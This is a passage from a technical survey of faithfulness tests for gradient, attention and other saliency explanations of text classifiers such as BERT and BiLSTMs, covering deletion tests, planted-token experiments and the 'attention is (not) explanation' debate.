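Hase and colleagues instead trained the classifier from the start on both full texts and shortened copies. Every training batch included a second copy of each text, with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When random tokens were removed, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models, and the removal method made little difference to their accuracy.

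This training changed which saliency method looked better on SNLI. On the ordinary models, Anchors (a method that looks for a set of words that almost always produces the same prediction) had a sufficiency of 11.9 points, against 20.0 for LIME, where lower is better. On the mask-trained models, Anchors had 31.0 and LIME had 27.1.

The only plain gradient score in the experiment did very badly on both kinds of model. Its comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 2.6 points on the ordinary models and 3.0 on the mask-trained ones, compared with 52.4 and 45.7 for LIME. But Hase and colleagues computed this score by summing the signed derivatives at each embedding, and BERT's first LayerNorm forces that sum to zero. The saliency scores were probably mostly rounding error, so these results aren't evidence about the faithfulness of the dot product or the norms.

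*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines training on masked text with recomputed scores. The procedure masks the top-scored tokens, computes new scores for the masked text, and repeats until every token is masked. At each step, it checks statistically whether the masked text still resembles the model's training data. A scoring method passes only if the model performs worse than it does under random masking. Because the procedure needs no retraining between steps, it can test a single model, and even a single text.

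This approach requires training the model on randomly masked text. Such training encourages a classifier to rely on many redundant words, so its heat-maps may differ from those of an ordinary classifier for the same task. Random masks also differ from the masks that a saliency method chooses. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations in the last round of training, but the explanations kept changing as the weights changed, and the resulting models sometimes scored much like ordinary ones.

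### Masking at random in proportion to the scores

Ordinary deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a "soft" test that also uses the size of the scores. They credit this test to a 2024 paper by Zhao and Shan. To measure soft sufficiency, the test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, which is between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The output should stay close to the original. To measure soft comprehensiveness, the test keeps each embedding with a probability of one minus the score, and the output should change a lot. The test divides both results by the effect of replacing every embedding with zeros. Unlike ordinary sufficiency, soft sufficiency is better when it is higher.

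Zhao and Shan designed the test to avoid unnatural inputs, but it does not seem to, because every random copy still has whole tokens replaced with zeros, as in a hard deletion test. Huang and Chan themselves list unnatural inputs among the remaining limitations.

Huang and Chan also found that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which improves its sufficiency whether or not it picks the right tokens. For film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while gradient-times-input kept 19 tokens and got 0.086. Random scores beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 tokens.

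Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target and every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37, and their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, average 0.53. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. On the same film reviews, gradient-times-input now scores 0.570 and random scores 0.551.

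With the correction, gradient-times-input beat random scores on sufficiency on each of five datasets, with both the Llama model and a similar-sized Mistral model. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores did better than gradient-times-input on SST-2 for both models (0.312 against 0.303 for Llama, and 0.466 against 0.384 for Mistral). With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores did better on comprehensiveness on all three classification datasets. These results don't apply directly to the dot product, which can be negative and so must be rescaled or have its sign removed before it can serve as a probability.

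The correction also has a drawback, because raising scores to a power preserves their order but changes their relative sizes, which were the reason for using a soft test. On SST-2, most methods beat random on sufficiency only at targets between about 0.5 and 0.65. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs more context to do the task or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

### Comparing scores across models

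Some researchers have used deletion scores to decide which of two models is easier to explain. Crothers and colleagues tested this idea with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. Their measure, fidelity, is one minus the average share of tokens they had to mask, in order of integrated gradients, before the label changed. A text whose label never changes counts as zero.

On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa had similar F1 scores, 0.903 and 0.907, but their fidelity scores were 0.304 and 0.118. The gap comes from comments whose label never changed, which made up 9% of the total for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. If these figures describe the same comments, the labels that did change took masking about 16% of the tokens for RoBERTa and 67% for BERT, so RoBERTa had sharper explanations on those comments despite its lower overall fidelity.

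About 91% of the comments in the dataset were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged labels were mostly correct. Fidelity also changed with training unrelated to explanations. For BERT on another set of online comments, it rose from 0.103 to 0.805 after training on examples from one kind of adversarial attack, and to 0.321 after training on examples from another.

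Comparing scores between models is fairer when each score is set against the range possible on that model. Hase and colleagues found the best possible scores on short SST-2 texts by trying every possible set of tokens. LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.42 points out of a possible 56.29 on the ordinary models, and 45.75 out of a possible 49.26 on the mask-trained models. LIME therefore reached 93% of the maximum in both cases, although its raw score was almost 7 points lower on the mask-trained models.

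Trying every set of tokens is impossible for long texts, so the maximum has to come from an approximate search. Madsen and colleagues instead use the random curve and the fully masked score as reference points, which takes much less computation. But if one class is very common, a classifier can do well with every token masked. The area in the denominator is then close to zero, which makes the result unstable.

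### Different tests, different winners

Comparing methods is safer within a single model, where they all have the same range, but which method does best still depends on the test and the dataset. The table gives Huang and Chan's results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2 and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Their deletion and insertion tests measure how often the label differs from the original as tokens are removed or restored in order of their scores. Value Zeroing is a form of occlusion that sets the vectors of one token at a time to zero.

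| Dataset and test | Better if | Attention | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | Value Zeroing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deletion | higher | 0.331 | 0.274 | 0.306 | 0.346 | 0.287 |
| SST-2, insertion | lower | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.175 | 0.258 |
| SST-2, corrected sufficiency | higher | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.594 | 0.549 |
| SST-2, corrected comprehensiveness | higher | 0.296 | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.312 |
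| BoolQ, deletion | higher | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| BoolQ, insertion | lower | 0.189 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.190 | 0.209 |
| BoolQ, corrected sufficiency | higher | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BoolQ, corrected comprehensiveness | higher | 1.574 | 2.221 | 2.195 | 1.557 | 1.888 |

On BoolQ, both gradient scores beat attention in all four tests. On SST-2, attention beat gradient-times-input in three tests, and random scores did best in the fourth. Value Zeroing did best in three SST-2 tests but came last in one BoolQ test. Grad-ELLM had the best average for corrected comprehensiveness, but it had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers it used for each dataset and model based on its results in these same soft tests.

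Tests also give conflicting results on whether the dot product or the norm is more faithful. In the masking tests of Atanasova and colleagues, the norms did better on every classifier, including an LSTM for film reviews. In the retraining test, the dot product did much better on LSTMs for film reviews, scoring 28.4 to the norm's 3.1 on IMDB. The two studies used different tests, datasets and norms, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

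### What a good score establishes

A comprehensiveness score better than the random baseline means that replacing the tokens ranked highest by the saliency method lowers the model's confidence more than replacing random ones, at least for the type of replacement tested. This is a causal effect even when the altered text is strange, and a developer can learn from it that a classifier reacts to actors' names, for example. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the saliency method may be wrong, other words may carry the same information, or the classifier may respond oddly to gaps.

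A good score on a deletion test shows that an explanation is faithful only if the test captures what "used by the model" means. Hase and colleagues built a search that tries up to 1,000 sets of tokens and keeps any change that improves the test result, without using the model's internals. It did better than LIME and integrated gradients in almost every comparison. Even picking the best of many random sets beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If the deletion test defines a good explanation, the main reason to use a gradient is that it needs one forward and one backward pass instead of up to 1,000 runs of the model.

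De Cao and colleagues object to explanations found by searching for the smallest part of an input that preserves a model's answer. Suppose a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" returns a single 8. This explanation has perfect sufficiency, but it leaves out nearly all the 8s and 1s that the model counted. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the goal of the search, and that anyone who can define "used by the model" precisely can search for that instead. De Cao and colleagues could check what the model had counted in the digit task, but nobody knows in advance which words a classifier used in an ordinary film review.

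## Tests with planted words whose importance is known

An experimenter can get around this problem by planting an invented word that always determines the label in the training texts. A classifier should learn to rely on that word, and a faithful saliency method should rank it first. Bastings and colleagues tested saliency methods this way on BERT and an LSTM. On BERT, the gradient norm found the planted words almost every time, while the dot product mostly failed. On the LSTM, the dot product usually did better.

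### The protocol

The experiment used three datasets with two labels each. SST-2 contains sentences averaging about 20 tokens, IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments. One toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas a review's label depends on its overall sentiment.

Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that did not occur in the data, such as #0 and #1, and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

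- Single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 fix the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the label is 0 if #0 comes before #1, and 1 if #1 comes before #0.

They included the pairs because real shortcuts, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, often depend on context and order.

To plant a shortcut, they copied a random text from the dataset, inserted the special tokens at random positions and gave the copy the label the rule required, regardless of its original label. The tokens of a pair were at most 50 tokens apart. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the pairs, they also inserted one of the two tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that a token on its own would not predict the label.

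They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the trained models averaged over 99.9% accuracy, with a minimum of 99.7%. The planted label contradicts the original one about half the time, and models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts. The words of the review therefore didn't help predict the label, so a model can be nearly perfect only if the planted tokens outweigh the rest of the text. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

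Precision is the share of the top places in the ranking that planted tokens occupy, counting only the first place for a single token and the first two for a pair. The mean rank is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token, averaged across texts. If the two tokens of a pair rank 1st and 12th in a text, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 12. A perfect method has a precision of 1, with a mean rank of 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs.

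### Opposite results on BERT and the LSTM

The tables give precision, with the mean rank in brackets. The gradient scores and integrated gradients explain the logit. Integrated gradients uses 100 points, and LIME uses 3,000 copies of the text with random tokens replaced by the "unknown" token.

| BERT | Dot product | Gradient L2 norm | Signed gradient mean | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | LIME |
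|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single | 0.29 (17) | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (12) | 0.71 (2) | 0.98 (1) |
| SST-2, context | 0.58 (17) | 0.99 (2) | 0.44 (21) | 0.58 (13) | 0.88 (7) |
| SST-2, ordered | 0.31 (24) | 1.00 (2) | 0.42 (21) | 0.71 (6) | 0.77 (5) |
| IMDB, single | 0.59 (106) | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (132) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) |
| IMDB, context | 0.35 (214) | 0.87 (2) | 0.38 (203) | 0.62 (110) | 0.77 (97) |
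| IMDB, ordered | 0.50 (189) | 0.96 (2) | 0.41 (206) | 0.61 (82) | 0.71 (56) |
| Toxicity, single | 0.41 (33) | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (48) | 0.69 (4) | 1.00 (1) |
| Toxicity, context | 0.43 (88) | 0.99 (2) | 0.45 (70) | 0.50 (63) | 0.59 (77) |
| Toxicity, ordered | 0.47 (69) | 1.00 (2) | 0.44 (72) | 0.47 (40) | 0.78 (21) |

On BERT, the gradient norm was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in every row, and the L1 and L2 norms gave the same results. LIME matched the gradient norm on single planted tokens but often missed one token of a pair. On IMDB texts with the context shortcut, finding both planted tokens would require reading 97 tokens of LIME's ranking, but only 2 of the gradient norm's.

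| LSTM | Dot product | Gradient L2 norm | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single | 1.00 (1) | 0.95 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.06 (11) |
| SST-2, context | 0.76 (8) | 0.50 (11) | 0.72 (11) | 0.84 (6) | 0.10 (16) |
| SST-2, ordered | 0.92 (3) | 0.51 (15) | 0.83 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 0.10 (17) |
| IMDB, single | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.00 (120) |
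| IMDB, context | 0.35 (212) | 0.50 (22) | 0.67 (118) | 0.66 (82) | 0.01 (161) |
| IMDB, ordered | 0.81 (24) | 0.52 (50) | 0.80 (97) | 0.80 (40) | 0.01 (162) |
| Toxicity, single | 1.00 (1) | 0.37 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.03 (27) |
| Toxicity, context | 0.68 (16) | 0.54 (26) | 0.95 (3) | 0.85 (8) | 0.07 (36) |
| Toxicity, ordered | 0.88 (5) | 0.56 (13) | 0.95 (3) | 0.66 (33) | 0.06 (36) |

On the LSTM, the dot product ranked the planted token first in every single-token test. The norm did as well or nearly as well on the film reviews, but on Toxicity it usually ranked the token second. On the six pairs, the norm's precision was between 0.50 and 0.56, about what a method would get by finding only one token of each pair.

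The dot product gave perfect results on single tokens but was less reliable on pairs. Its precision was 0.92 on ordered pairs in SST-2 but only 0.35 on the context shortcut in IMDB, where its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for a random ranking. One of the two tokens probably had a strongly negative score, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking.

These results agree with the masking tests of Atanasova and colleagues on BERT, where norms beat signed products, but disagree with them on LSTMs. Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier once, so their results don't show how much precision varies between training runs, but a gap as large as 0.99 versus 0.29 is unlikely to be due to chance.

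### Whether LayerNorm explains the failure on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. This might explain why the norm works better on BERT, but less noisy gradients should help the dot product too.

The LayerNorm derivation explains more of the results. If the software uses BERT's summed embeddings before the first LayerNorm, neither the dot product nor the signed mean could reliably find the planted tokens, but the norm still could. In that case, integrated gradients with a zero baseline should rank tokens the same way the dot product does.

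The integrated gradients results match this closely. On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same precision as the dot product to two decimal places in all nine cases, whether the path has 100 points or 1,000. On the LSTM, which has no LayerNorm, their precision differs by as much as 0.32.

Using the probability instead of the logit also made no difference to integrated gradients on BERT with a zero baseline. This too follows from the derivation, because the probability barely changes as the embeddings shrink. But with a mask-token baseline, using the probability lowered precision on single tokens in SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.48.

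The signed gradient mean is weaker evidence. It failed on BERT as predicted, but it also did badly on the LSTM, where its precision ranged from 0.20 to 0.60 and LayerNorm can't be the reason.

The mean ranks indicate that the dot product tended to give the planted token an extreme score, often with the wrong sign. On SST-2, it ranked the single planted token first in 29% of texts, but the token's mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must have been between 23 and 24, which is near the bottom of such short texts. On IMDB, it ranked the token first in 59% of texts, and the same calculation gives an average rank of about 257 in the rest, again near the bottom.

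Rounding error could produce this pattern. The error in a dot product grows with the size of the terms that cancel, and the planted token has the gradient with the largest norm, so its score would tend to have the largest error. The sign of that error is unrelated to the token's effect on the label. If this explanation is right, ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores should recover many of the planted tokens on SST-2 and IMDB.

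Rounding errors explain the exact match in precision less well. If they were independent at each point of the path, integrated gradients would partly average them out and order the tokens differently. So either the errors repeat from point to point, or the scores contain a small systematic component.

The LayerNorm explanation is an inference from published numbers. The paper describes an embedding only as the output of a trainable layer, so it is unclear whether the embedding includes the position and segment vectors and whether it is taken before or after LayerNorm. The equal precisions suggest that it is the summed vector before LayerNorm, because with either of the other vectors the path from zero would change more than the scale of LayerNorm's input. Computing the dot product on the same models after the first LayerNorm, or with LayerNorm's divisor held constant, would test the explanation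 directly.

### "Dragon" and "lizard"

The choice of score also affected an earlier test. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) took 30% of the SST training texts and added "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones. For a BERT classifier, the planted word was the highest-scoring token in 12.1% of such texts with the gradient and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

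Both scores were averages over the embedding dimensions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues preferred an average to the L2 norm because it shows which tokens count for and against a prediction, so they must have kept the signs. Bastings and colleagues attribute the poor results to this choice, but their signed mean found 41% of single tokens in SST-2, more than three times as many, so that choice can't explain all of the failure.

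The rest may come from the test's design. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so BERT could often have predicted the label from the ordinary words. In some reviews, a higher score for another word may therefore have been correct. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report checking that the classifier relied on the planted words, for example by adding "dragon" to negative reviews.

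They also examined a naturally occurring shortcut. In 100 IMDB reviews that contained a numeric rating, replacing the rating with its opposite changed BERT's label in 34% of cases and lowered the probability of the original label in 85%. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scored tokens in 64% of reviews for the gradient and 78% for integrated gradients. These results are much better than those for "dragon" and "lizard", but the criterion was also easier because the rating only had to be in the top five.

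Even with a useful ranking, a person may not be able to identify a shortcut. In a small study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them from the explanations of ten misclassified reviews. The students could also try their own texts on the model. They identified 31.6% of the planted words with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a method that highlighted words in the most influential training examples.

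### Texts assembled from several documents

Another way to know roughly where the evidence lies is to join pieces of texts with different labels. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of their test sets and joined them ten at a time. If the classifier labels such a hybrid as positive, the highest-scored word should come from a sentence taken from a positive review. The classifier needs no special training for this test, and every sentence remains intact.

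The experiments used Yelp reviews with two labels and newsgroup posts with 20 topics. They also used networks trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural from the words before it. In "the children with the telescope", the evidence is "children", even though "telescope" is closer to the verb. When the prediction was correct, the test counted a success if the subject had the highest score.

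The table gives the share of successes for the gradient of the logit. A GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM, and the quasi-recurrent networks QGRU and QLSTM combine a CNN's windows with a memory like that of a GRU or LSTM. The last column shows how often the subject was the word just before the verb.

| Network | Yelp: dot product | Yelp: norm | Yelp: random | Topics: dot product | Topics: norm | Topics: random | Verbs: dot product | Verbs: norm | Verbs: last word |
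|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| LSTM | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| QGRU | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| QLSTM | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| CNN | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.21 | | | |

The dot product beat the norm in every comparison. On Yelp, the norm was about as good as picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to its inability to separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, which matters in texts that mix praise and complaints. When the network labels a hybrid as positive, "terrible" may have the highest norm, and this counts as an error even if "terrible" affected the output more than any other word. The norm doesn't have this problem in the planted-token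 test, because the planted tokens all support the predicted label.

On the two quasi-recurrent networks, the dot product found the subject less often than a rule that always picks the last word. Integrated gradients, multiplied by the embedding in the same way, raised the success rate from 0.62 to 0.87 on the QGRU and from 0.56 to 0.84 on the QLSTM.

The expected answers are only approximately right. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a network can predict a plural verb from "few" instead of the subject. Poerner and colleagues accept that the absolute success rates are therefore unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

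In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to DistilBERT. They joined two or four texts into a "mosaic", half of them from the class to be explained, and used only texts that the classifier labelled correctly on their own. Positive scores should fall on the texts from that class and negative scores on the others. The TextFocus measure is the share of the total absolute score, adjusted for text length, that falls where it should. For example, if the texts from the class have average positive and negative scores of 0.6 and −0.1, and the others have 0.2 and −0.3, TextFocus is (0.6 + 0.3) / 1.2 = 0.75.

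On two sets of film reviews and a set of tweets labelled by emotion, the signed gradient mean and gradient-times-input both scored about 0.5, which is chance level. Integrated gradients with the "unknown" token as its baseline scored 0.83 to 0.94, and LIME scored 0.85 to 0.90. The chance-level scores are consistent with the LayerNorm derivation, which also applies to DistilBERT.

But LayerNorm may not be the whole reason. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and a slightly noisy copy of the input, also scored near chance with the mask token as its baseline. With enough points and little noise, it should come close to integrated gradients, which did well with that baseline, so its failure suggests that the added noise or a detail of the software affected some of the results. Mariotti and colleagues left out the norms because they wanted scores that could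 be negative, so they didn't test the score that did best on BERT.

We can be most certain which inputs matter to a network when its rules are known in advance, as with the hand-built LSTMs of Hao (2020). Bastings and colleagues accept this but doubt that findings from such networks apply to models trained on real data. Their own protocol provides less certainty, but it tests ordinary architectures on mostly real texts.

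### How far planted tokens resemble real shortcuts

A planted token is easier to find than most real cues because it determines the label every time. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) compares the two directly, using the gradient L2 norm on BERT to group texts by which tokens had high scores. When a two-token rule was planted in SST-2, one of the three groups contained all 227 texts with the rule and no others.

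Ebert and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a numeric rating. The best group consisted almost entirely of reviews with ratings but included only half of the 245. Most of the other half had at most one digit among their five highest-scored tokens. The norm may have been low for ratings that BERT used, or BERT may have relied on other words in those reviews. Ebert and colleagues note that real patterns are subtler and do not determine the label.

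Tests with planted words also cover only shortcuts that consist of particular words. Some classifiers that compare two sentences predict that the second follows from the first whenever the two share most of their words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that a heat-map can't reveal this shortcut, because even a correct one would highlight nearly every word.

The accuracy check doesn't prove that a classifier uses both tokens in a pair. A model that reacted to #0 even without the context token would still label every test text with the context shortcut correctly. If the LSTM had learned this simpler rule, the norm's precision of about 0.5 would be the faithful result. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this rule, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on test texts with lone tokens.

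Texts where the invented tokens have no effect would also test for false alarms. A method that always gave unfamiliar tokens the highest scores would get perfect precision in this experiment without reflecting anything the classifier did. This is a particular concern for the gradient norm on BERT, where a shorter embedding before LayerNorm makes the gradient longer. If the invented tokens had short embeddings, their gradient norms would be inflated regardless of how BERT used them. Measuring the norm on these texts would show whether this happened.

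The choice between the two scores also arises for language models, since interpretability software from Google's PAIR research group offers both the gradient L2 norm and the dot product for prompts to Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The BERT results are a poor guide to that choice, because the LayerNorm derivation for the dot product does not apply to many decoder-only models. A developer can instead use the protocol of Bastings and colleagues as they intended, by planting the suspected kind of shortcut in the training data for a model of the same architecture and checking which score identifies it.

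## Gradient scores against attention in classifiers with one attention layer

Many text classifiers produce attention weights, which developers can use instead of gradient scores and which need no backward pass. Starting in 2019, researchers disputed whether these weights explain a classifier's predictions, mostly by testing recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer.

### One weight per token

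The encoder, usually a BiLSTM, turns the embeddings into a hidden vector *h* for each position. The attention layer gives each hidden vector a score, for example *v* · tanh(*Wh*), where *v* and *W* are learned, and softmax turns the scores into weights α that add up to 1. The output layer receives only the weighted average of the hidden vectors. With two classes, the logit is again the sum of α*u* over all positions, where *u* is the logit the output layer would give for that position's hidden vector alone.

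A position affects the average only in proportion to its attention weight, so a weight of 0.8 on "waste" in a film review seems to show that the word decided the label. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) lists several papers that claim attention makes models interpretable, including one that Wallace co-wrote.

However, a position with a large α can have a *u* that is close to zero or opposite in sign to the prediction. A BiLSTM's hidden vector for "waste" also contains information from the rest of the review.

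### Rank correlations with gradients

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the predictions. They tested both expectations on classifiers for film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles and medical records, and on models for question answering and SNLI.

Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is the absolute value of gradient-times-input, because they took the derivative at each token's own one-hot entry. They also blocked the gradient at the attention layer, because they wanted to know how the output depends on the words when the attention weights stay fixed at the values shown in the heat-map. The score therefore leaves out any effect that a word has by changing the attention weights.

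They also deleted each token in turn, without holding the attention weights constant, and measured how much the output changed. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the methods agree on the order of about 69% of pairs.

The table gives the average τ between attention weights and each measure. Where there are two numbers, each is for one of the two classes. The averaging encoder processes each word separately, with one linear layer and a ReLU.

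| Dataset | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: deletion | Averaging encoder: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
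| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI-2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed only weakly with either measure on the BiLSTM, but fairly well with the gradient on the averaging encoder. Part of that agreement arises because the gradient score they used has the attention weight as a factor. In the averaging encoder, each hidden vector depends on a single word, so gradient-times-input is exactly α*u* if the attention weights are held constant and the layer has no biases.

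In a BiLSTM, each word affects every hidden vector. The gradient at a word is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the attention weight at the position it reaches, so the word's own attention weight appears in only one term. This fits Jain and Wallace's suggested explanation that the BiLSTM computes attention from hidden vectors that any word may have influenced, while the heat-map shows the weights over the original words.

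Irrelevant words could also have lowered τ, because τ counts every pair of tokens, including pairs that hardly matter to the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that such noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much. On average, τ was over 0.2 higher between deletion and gradients than between deletion and attention, except on SNLI.

A low correlation between attention and gradient scores shows that attention is unfaithful only if the gradient scores are faithful, and Jain and Wallace say they don't treat gradients as ground truth. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, as gradients and single-word deletion can be when either of two words is enough for the label. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic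 that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use them as the explanation instead.

### Different weights, same prediction

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained classifier and kept everything else fixed. They first shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the median change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

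They then searched for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01 for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts in every dataset, they found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of "positive" was 0.01 with both.

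Texts that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed those predictions a lot, and the search found few distant alternatives to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are such strong evidence that the prediction falls when those words receive too little attention.

When a classifier is confident, it is easier to find different attention weights that count as leaving its prediction unchanged. In the film review, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any probability below 0.02, which means any logit below about −3.9. Weights that change the logit from −5 to −15 would therefore count.

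Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject this second experiment. The attention layer computes its weights from the hidden vectors, and the rest of the network was trained with those weights. Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text, with values that perhaps no trained attention layer would produce. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it's unsurprising that many combinations of 179 weights preserve the single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation of a prediction even if it isn't the only one.

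"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. The paper dropped the last two datasets because a model that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything. The newsgroup posts had also produced the lowest correlations among the classification tasks.

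Next, they trained a second BiLSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this requires a single set of parameters that works for all texts. The resulting weights were less extreme, but on IMDB they still diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.615, and the second model's F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

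Finally, they used the different sets of weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. They fixed the weights in advance for each text, except in one version that learned its own. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
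| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights were the best or within 0.001 of the best on every dataset, while the imitator's were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention weights contain meaningful information about which tokens matter. But a word can be useful to the simple classifier even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it. The weights may also reveal the BiLSTM's prediction to the simple classifier, for example if the BiLSTM puts its attention on "wonderful" in reviews it classifies as positive and on "slow" in reviews it classifies as negative.

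The imitator is a problem for using attention to explain which words matter, because it predicts almost as the original does while attending to positions whose words are poor evidence. Its encoder presumably carries information from the informative words to those positions. Bastings and Filippova describe a related result by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give little attention to certain words while still demonstrably relying on them. A gradient with respect to the embeddings would at least follow the information back to the original words, but neither experiment measured whether gradient scores did so. Attention weights may also be more informative in a classifier that has not been trained to hide which words it uses.

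### Zeroing attention weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights identify the hidden vectors that matter to the output layer, leaving aside which words those vectors represent. They set attention weights to zero in ranked order, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the predicted class changed. They used four datasets, with topics or star ratings as classes, and compared four rankings:

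- random order;
- the attention weights;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- attention-times-gradient, the product of the weight and that gradient.

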